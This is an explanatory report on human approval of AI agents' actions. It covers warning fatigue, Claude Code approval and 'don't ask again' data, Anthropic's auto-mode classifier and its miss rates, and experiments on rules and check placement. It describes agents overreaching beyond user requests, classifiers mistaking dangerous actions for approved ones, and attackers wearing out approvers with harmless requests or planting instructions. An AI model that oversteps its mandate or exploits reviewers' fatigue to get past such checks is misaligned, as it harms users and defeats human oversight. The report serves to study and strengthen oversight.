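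Because brain scans and eye movements show attention rather than decisions, Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. The warnings always looked the same for some people and changed for others, for example by turning red, zooming in or jiggling. According to Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*, 55% of people with the unchanging warnings were still behaving safely at the end, compared with nearly 80% of those with the changing ones.

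A request that jiggles might get Maria's attention, but it wouldn't help her judge the deletion. A layout that changed with the action would be more useful. If requests to delete rows always looked different from requests to count them, the difference would also show her which kind of action she was being asked to approve.

People don't ignore all warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. A connection warning means the browser could not verify a website's identity.

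| Warning | How often people continued anyway |
|---|---|
| Dangerous software or fake websites, both browsers | 9% to 23% |
| Connection, Firefox | 33.0% |
| Connection, Chrome | 70.2% |

Warnings about dangerous sites were nearly always right, while many connection warnings came from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. Chrome also repeated its connection warning on every visit, whereas Firefox remembered the user's decision by default. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. Frequency can't explain the whole gap between the browsers, because Firefox users also needed three clicks to continue and Chrome users only one. Agents' approval requests are more like Chrome's connection warnings, since they are frequent and usually concern something harmless.

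### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. They rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% of commands if 3 in 100 deserved refusal. Testing whether people notice bad commands requires showing them some.

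Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Every planted command was dangerous, so the study doesn't give a d′. If the testers approved harmless commands 97% of the time throughout, like Claude Code's ordinary users, their d′ would have been roughly 0.93 early on and 0.24 after 50 requests. By the end, they would hardly have distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

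There are several reasons to treat this study with caution. Anthropic published it to justify replacing most of these requests with automated review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have reasonably approved a dangerous command because they thought it could do no harm in a test environment. Most of the practitioners that Salerno and colleagues surveyed also said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than developers at work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

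The contrast with plans is even harder to interpret. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and the agent then revises the plan before doing any work. Plans are also longer than commands and probably rarer. The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans were approved.

### "Don't ask again"

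People can also stop the requests from appearing. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

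*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to "always allow". It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users' review of actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had not shown what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script.

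If Maria clicks "don't ask again" when records-helper requests approval to count customers, and the application saves her answer for the whole tool, her approval also covers the deletion an hour later.

Software that learns rules from past approvals can make the same mistake. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Forty quick approvals may mean that Maria trusts these deletions, or only that she had work to finish. If she was hurrying, a rule based on those approvals would keep allowing deletions that she had never considered carefully.

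Skipping approval requests doesn't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Relying on interruption may work for a long coding task that somebody is watching, but a deletion can finish before Maria has time to stop it.

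The same document describes a Google DeepMind warning that attackers may deliberately wear approvers out. An attacker who could influence records-helper might make it send 60 harmless requests before the harmful one.

### Letting a model review the calls

To solve this, Anthropic took most of the decisions away from users. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another default. On October 22, the company announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week.

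Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether a call may run. Some calls, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, need no review. The others go to a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and the classifier looks more carefully at any call the filter flags. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve calls again.

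The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted commands. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at recognizing overreach. When it received only the calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly asked for. Human approvers may use this information differently, but the results are further reason to show them the user's instruction and to treat the agent's reason with suspicion.

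Anthropic tested this earlier version on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and 52 real cases of overreach. The table adds d′ and c, calculated on the assumption that all the ordinary calls were acceptable.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreach let through | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.88 | 0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.61 | −0.85 |

The second stage helps the system tell overreach from acceptable actions, but it also makes the system more likely to approve, so more overreach gets through. The test had only 52 cases, so the true share of overreach let through could easily be 10% or 30%. Each case was an action that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

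In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. The classifier could make the same mistake with Maria's request, "Clear out the customers we no longer need."

The main argument for automated review is that approvers make worse decisions when they are tired. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The classifier's performance also didn't decline as sessions got longer.

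Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

Outside tests support the classifier less clearly. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, such attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had little left to prevent. The classifier missed 7% of a different set of artificial attacks, designed to find its weaknesses, even after improvements.

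Michael and Roesner object that users often can't see or control how an automated reviewer decides. They think companies are forcing users to choose between constant approval requests and an opaque model. They want products to show when a model makes the decision and to give people practical ways to set their own limits. Anthropic warned in the earlier post that someone who reviews every action carefully may be worse off with the classifier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

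A firm could have the classifier choose which requests people see. If 10 calls in 1,000 were unacceptable and the published error rates applied, it would flag about 8 of them, along with 4 harmless calls. Maria would get about 12 requests instead of 1,000 and should refuse about two thirds of them. She would have far more reason to read each one, but she would never see the other 2 unacceptable calls.

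### Rules that mostly said "ask"

An August 2026 experiment by Yan partly tests whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. The 113 participants did not work in software.

Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach.

One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group of 44, a model had decided beforehand which actions could run without approval, and it referred 10 actions to the participants, including all 7 cases of overreach. A third group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. All three groups saw the same descriptions of the actions.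 The table shows how often people approved overreach when the assistant asked.

| Overreach | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
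| Post publicly about traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The second group's results are discouraging for filtering requests. Seven of the ten requests it saw were overreach, yet it approved slightly more of those seven than the first group did, which had to decide about everything. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so the first group had little time to tire of the requests. Filtering might help more over a working week.

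The third group had the highest approval rate for every action, but the gap between 40.3% and 66.8% doesn't reflect only the effect of setting rules. People in this group saw a request only if their own rule for that action was "ask". A "never" rule blocked the action automatically, so the 66.8% excludes the most cautious answers.

Counting every outcome avoids that problem. Of the 245 overreaching actions in the third group, 148 (60.4%) went ahead. People approved 133 of these when asked, and 15 ran under "allow" rules. The rate was still lower when people were asked about everything, at 40.3%, a difference of about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32).

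Even this comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the third group alone. Among the people recruited before that, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. The groups also differed in how many requests they saw and whether they had thought about rules beforehand, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

The rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without stopping anything the task required. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule. Some people also changed their minds. When their rule was "ask" but they had earlier answered "never" to a similar example, they approved 24 of 56 actions.

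Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveler might be pleased that the assistant offered to call the airport, even though she hadn't asked it to. But that action doesn't explain the gap, because the approval rates excluding it are still 32.4% for the first group and 60.7% for the third.

Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time when the time spent setting them is included. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a firm can't judge whether its rules are working by how satisfied approvers are.

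### Where to place the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should stop during a long task so that somebody can check its work. Their model tries to minimize the time a person needs to get the whole task done correctly. A simplified version for a stretch of n steps is:

expected extra time = C + (1 − pⁿ) × (D + R)

Here C is the time needed to check the result, and p is the chance that each step is right. D is the average time needed to find and explain an error, and R is the average time the agent needs to redo the work. With ten steps that are each 90% reliable, the chance of at least one error is about 65%. Checking after every step would take too long, but checking only at the end lets an early error spoil everything after it. If the agent goes wrong at step 2, it has to redo nine steps if the check comes after step 10, but only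 four if it comes after step 5.

The full model lets reliability and timing vary from step to step, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to stop for a check. The researchers tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks with checks along the way took 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred having these checks.

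These results measure efficiency and don't show whether people approve harmful actions. Nearly every task contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The agent could also redo work it got wrong, whereas records-helper can't undo a deletion if nobody saved a copy. The researchers suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

The model also assumes that a check reveals whether the work so far is right. In the researchers' earlier study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 tasks. If each added check makes people less attentive to the next, as the research on habituation suggests, the best schedule would have fewer checks than the one the model produces.

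### A call, a plan or a rule

A firm can ask Maria to approve each call the agent makes, a plan for the whole task, or a standing rule for a kind of action. The three options differ in what she can know when she answers.

| | Single call | Plan | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she decides | just before the action | before the work begins | before she knows which actions will come up |
| What she can know | the exact command, the target and the number of rows | the purpose and the order of the steps | the kind of action |
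| What she may not know | how the call fits with the others | what the agent will find, and the final commands | the target, the extent and the reason |
| How often she decides | at every call | once per task, plus changes | once, until she changes the rule |

A plan is the best place to catch a wrong purpose or a missing step. If records-helper proposes to count the inactive customers and then delete them, Maria can see that it hasn't planned to save a copy. She might miss this if the agent asked her to approve each step separately. But she can't yet know that three of the customers have refund claims, because the agent hasn't looked at their records yet.

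Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The application has to compare later calls with the plan and ask again if the agent departs from it. Even when the agent keeps to the plan, the deletion needs its own request, because the application can't yet show the final list of customers when the plan is approved.

Standing rules work best when the details wouldn't change the answer. "Allow any change to the test copy" is a good rule because the data team reloads the copy every night. "Allow deletions" is a poor one, and so is a rule based only on what a tool can do, as Yan's tool labels were. "Never delete from the live database without a copy" would stop this deletion without relying on Maria's attention, if the application can check whether a copy exists.

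The amount covered by one request matters too. If records-helper asked about each of the 240 customers separately, Maria would probably stop reading long before the end. If it asked once about all of them, she couldn't consider each customer. The application could instead put the 237 customers without refund claims in one request and ask about the other 3 individually. Maria would then have four decisions, and the three that need thought would stand out.

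Approvers will still get tired if there are enough requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, assigning review to those with the right expertise, and monitoring approvals for signs of declining attention. The firm could also copy Anthropic's test by occasionally showing approvers a dangerous request that can't run. If approvers caught most of these in their first 30 requests of the day but few after that, the firm could send the thirty-first request to somebody else.
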